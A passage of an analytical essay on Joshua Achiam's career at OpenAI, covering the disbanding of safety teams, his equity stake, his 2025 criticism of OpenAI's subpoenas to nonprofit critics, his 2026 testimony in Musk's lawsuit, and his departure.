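Achiam wrote in the thread that he had faith OpenAI's investments in safety would pay off. Six months later Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and complained that his team had not received the resources it had been promised. But Sutskever wrote in a farewell post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. At the end of 2024 the company also dissolved Campbell's AGI Readiness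 team. About half its members left OpenAI, including Campbell, who testified that the mission would be hard to achieve without that kind of work.

OpenAI's account in 2026 was more reassuring. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee. He said that about 200 people worked on safety, in teams covering guardrails, severe risks, alignment and the rules for how models should behave. He also said that other teams had taken on some of the disbanded teams' research, and that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The requests are better evidence than the headcount that OpenAI takes safety seriously, because delaying a model sets the company back.

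Achiam was therefore right that OpenAI spent real effort on safety, and it still does. His faith looks less justified for long-term work on AI much more capable than today's, which was the job of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Experience led Toner and McCauley to share his old fear of commercial incentives. They wrote in the Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

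### How much his shares matter

Achiam did not say in his disclosure in the thread how much he stood to gain. In court, he put his stake at more than $10 million and said he did not know its exact value, according to Local News Matters. The American Bazaar (2026) reported the same minimum. Lopatto and Field's courtroom notes differ slightly, recording that he held millions of dollars in shares and had also sold some for more than $10 million.

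These are 2026 figures, and he had less at stake when he signed. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion at the time of the trial, roughly ten times the $86 billion valuation in the share sale planned for late 2023. Shares worth $10 million in 2026 would have been worth very roughly $1 million then. His holding then could have been larger or smaller, since $10 million is a minimum and he may have received or sold shares in between. Even $1 million is enough to affect someone's judgement, especially when the company might be worthless within a week.

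Achiam's financial interest in OpenAI is a good reason to be careful with the parts of the thread that readers must take on trust, such as his impression that Altman had always been candid with him. It matters much less for the parts they can check. Whether the board gave the staff a case doesn't depend on Achiam's finances, and neither do WilmerHale's findings on the rushed process. Money also didn't reliably predict which side people took. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, voted to dismiss Altman.

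Some critics also kept quiet to protect their equity. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they signed a promise not to disparage the company. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his equity to speak freely. Few others did, so in the months after the crisis the public was more likely to hear from contented employees like Achiam than from disillusioned former ones.

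## What he later said about OpenAI's governance and mission

In September 2024, Altman gave Achiam the job of helping OpenAI keep to its mission. Achiam continued to defend the company and the people who ran it, including under oath in 2026. But in October 2025 he publicly criticised how OpenAI treated its nonprofit critics, and his reasoning is hard to reconcile with one of his reasons for backing Altman in 2023.

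### Head of mission alignment

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team. Murati had announced her departure that day, and two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, were also leaving. Altman wrote that Achiam would work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" for the mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that the team had seven employees and was meant to promote the mission.

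Achiam's new job concerned the company's behaviour more than that of its models, but his job title is easy to misread. Mowshowitz at first thought Achiam led OpenAI's technical alignment work, and opened *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* with an apology for the mistake.

In 2023, the nonprofit board could defend the mission by dismissing the chief executive, but Achiam's team of seven inside the company could do little more than persuade Altman, who had chosen him to lead it. Achiam had some of the right experience, having argued with Altman about safety and governance for years, but he had also vouched for Altman in public. People who doubted Altman had little reason to see the appointment as a check on him.

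### The subpoena thread

By October 2025 Achiam was describing his role as something like a "public advocate". On 10 October Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, posted on X about a subpoena he had received from OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that a sheriff's deputy brought it to his home in August as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California bill requiring certain developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Legislators were still debating the bill when the subpoena came, and Calvin waited until the governor had signed it to tell the full story.

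OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its legal fight with Musk. Encode was not a party to the case but had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Many of the nine requests concerned links to Musk, which Calvin said did not exist. OpenAI also asked for the identity of everyone who funded Encode, and all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin believed the company was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. At least seven critical nonprofits received subpoenas, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*.

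Achiam replied to Calvin the same day in a thread that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He said the views were his own and did not give his opinion of SB 53, but he thought whistleblower protections were important and praised Calvin for speaking up. He also thought OpenAI had a legitimate interest in AI regulation and should work on bills like SB 53.

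He described the dispute over exit papers that had threatened departing employees' shares as OpenAI's "most significant crisis to date", even though he had lived through November 2023, when the company nearly fell apart. He called the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" for standing up for his beliefs, and said he was reassured to see everyone act quickly to correct the mistake. He concluded that OpenAI has to earn the public's trust, and could lose all of it if it ever even seemed "to put the little guy in our crosshairs".

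Achiam accepted that Musk was "out to get us", but he thought OpenAI could fight him on the public record. He wrote that the company could not do things "that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that its duty to all of humanity set a "remarkably high" bar. Dangerous misuse of power, he argued, is "the result of many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback". He offered the thread as pushback, but insisted that OpenAI was, by and large, an organisation people had reason to trust.

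OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a routine step in litigation. He wrote that Encode had sided with Musk early and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He said the deputy was working for the law firm's usual delivery service and had phoned ahead. When critics pointed to the request for "all" documents on SB 53, Kwon answered that this was standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that he also denied OpenAI had opposed the bill and said it had only submitted comments on fitting it with other standards.

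Kwon is probably right that lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, but his explanation doesn't fit the choice of targets very well. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Three of the other subpoenaed groups he knew of had filed no brief in the case, but they had all campaigned against OpenAI's plan to restructure.

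That still doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders set out to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee thought they might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Achiam's criticism applies either way, because he objected to OpenAI even appearing to threaten much weaker critics. Answering a broad subpoena is expensive and frightening for a three-person nonprofit, whatever the sender intended.

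His comparison with the exit papers was less reassuring than he may have hoped, because OpenAI had admitted and corrected that mistake, whereas Kwon defended the subpoenas. Mowshowitz thought Kwon's defense did more damage than the original requests. Some critics also blamed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and expected the tactics to continue as long as he stayed. If they were right, the tactics were a deliberate political strategy that one employee's objections would do little to change.

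Helen Toner also commented that day, praising some of OpenAI's safety work but condemning "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Achiam's language was much milder, and he accused no one of dishonesty. Still, the two had been on opposite sides in November 2023 and now agreed that the company had treated its critics badly.

Achiam kept his job, which is some evidence for his claim in the November thread that OpenAI tolerates blunt internal criticism. Mowshowitz reasonably saw the post as a real risk, though, since most employers expect staff not to air such complaints in public. Evidence that the criticism changed what the company did is much harder to find, as it is for his outburst in 2020.

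### The restructuring and the end of his team

OpenAI finalised its restructuring that same month. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the for-profit business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The exception appears to be Zico Kolter, the head of the safety and security committee, who sits only on the foundation's board. Almost the same people therefore have to represent both the foundation and the company when their interests differ.

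In the subpoena thread, Achiam defended the critics' right to be left alone without endorsing their criticism, and he did not say whether he thought the restructuring was good for the mission. Mowshowitz, by contrast, called the planned conversion one of the greatest thefts in human history, because he expected it to take away most of the charity's control and much of its financial stake.

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. A spokesperson called the change routine reorganisation and said the members would do similar work in their new roles, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. OpenAI did not disclose where they had gone, so outsiders could not tell how much of the work continued. The change came about four months after Achiam's criticism, but no report connects the two, and it seems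 unlikely to have been a punishment because OpenAI gave him a new senior title.

Achiam became chief futurist on 11 February. Panda (2026) reported in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that he still described his aim in the words of the mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said he would study how AI and AGI will reshape society and write analyses to help institutions prepare. He was to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company. Later that month Achiam called the role "novel and experimental", according to *OpenAI再失一名元老* (2026), a report on his career by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

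The new job suited Achiam because he thought of safety as a negotiation with the public, and people negotiate better when they know what is coming. But he had previously been responsible for whether OpenAI was living up to its mission, and now he mainly studied how the technology would affect people outside the company.

### Testifying for OpenAI

On 13 May 2026, Achiam testified for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit. Musk was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo past transactions so that OpenAI could return to its charitable purpose. This was the second time in under three years that Achiam had publicly supported Altman against people who wanted to remove him in the name of the mission.

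Much of his testimony concerned a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk called him a jackass. Musk had told the staff that he was leaving the board because Tesla would compete with OpenAI for researchers. He was also worried that Google's DeepMind would reach AGI first. "It sounded like he wanted to race toward AGI," Achiam said, according to Lopatto and Field's courtroom notes.

Musk remembered the exchange differently, having testified that he might have told someone not to be a jackass but had not meant to be offensive. Achiam's version is supported by a trophy that colleagues gave him afterwards, a statue of a donkey's gilded hindquarters. WIRED's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* identifies those colleagues as David Luan and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers showed the statue to the judge but decided not to show it to the jury. Achiam told the court it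 mattered to him that his colleagues thought it important to "stand up to very powerful people like Elon".

The story helped OpenAI because it made Musk look careless about safety, but it shows much less about whether OpenAI stayed careful after he left. In 2018, according to Local News Matters, Achiam thought it reckless to create AGI without first making sure it was safe, a position he had largely given up by 2023. On the stand he said Musk's plan had seemed obviously unsafe "based on our understanding at the time". That wording allows for his change of mind, but it makes the episode weaker evidence about how OpenAI should behave now, when it is itself racing several rivals.

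Achiam called OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone "one of the highest and noblest callings we could possibly have" and described his work as chief futurist as his best attempt to help the company fulfil it. He said that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard and that the company was deeply committed to both safety and the mission. Miller (2026) counts him among several witnesses who disputed Musk's claims that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust and abandoned its safety commitments.

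Achiam's testimony was warmer than his subpoena thread, which paired praise with a warning. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since OpenAI had called him and its lawyers chose what to ask. Musk's lawyers could have used the thread to show that the man in charge of mission alignment had feared OpenAI was becoming "a frightening power", but in the published accounts, their short cross-examination dealt with his shares.

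The trial did not settle whether Achiam was right about OpenAI's dedication to its mission. On 18 May, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury was only advisory, but its decision was unanimous and the judge accepted it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk announced he would appeal.

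### Leaving OpenAI

Achiam announced that he was leaving OpenAI in a long post on X in early July 2026, less than two months after testifying. His last working day would be 24 July. He recalled that he had joined at 25, when computers could neither talk nor think. He gave no specific reason for leaving.

Two developments at OpenAI might have influenced his decision to leave. In June the company had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, which would expose it further to the commercial incentives he had feared in 2019. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had joined to lead a team called Strategic Futures, and 智东西 reported that he and Achiam would overlap for a short handover. Achiam had been chief futurist for less than five months. The new team may have made his role redundant, or he may simply have been ready to leave after nearly nine years.

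He wrote in October 2025 that he would not be at OpenAI if it lacked "an extremely sincere commitment to good". He praised the company under oath in May, and people often leave companies they admire, so his departure in July doesn't necessarily mean he had stopped believing in that commitment.

### What changed after 2023

Achiam's opinion of Altman seems to have changed very little. He did not take back his defence of Altman's honesty in either the subpoena thread or his reported testimony, although several people behind the dismissal had by then described their distrust of Altman in the same trial. He also still believed that the public should be involved early. His criticism of the subpoenas follows from this belief, because a negotiation over acceptable risk is hardly fair if one side can make the other afraid to speak.

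Achiam's later account of how power is misused is harder to reconcile with what he wrote in 2023. One of his two reasons for supporting Altman's return was that no recent event had forced the board to act. Two years later he argued that dangerous misuse of power builds up through small, borderline choices. Toner described Altman's conduct similarly, as a pattern with no single cause. By Achiam's later standard, the lack of a triggering event should have counted for very little against the directors. This does not affect his other reason, that the directors never explained themselves to the staff.

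He could reply that the right response to small abuses is to object early, and that dismissing a chief executive over a weekend is different. The distinction is reasonable, but insiders can object early only if they know what is going on. In the two cases he discussed in the subpoena thread, Achiam spoke up after the public had learned of the problem from Kokotajlo, who had already left OpenAI, and from Calvin, who had never worked there.

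Objecting also works only if someone with authority acts on the objection. OpenAI backed down over the exit papers when affected employees complained loudly enough, but Kwon kept defending the subpoenas after hearing the objections to them. Achiam did not say in the thread what should happen when objections fail. In 2023 the next step would have been to go to the nonprofit board, most of whose members he had helped to push out.
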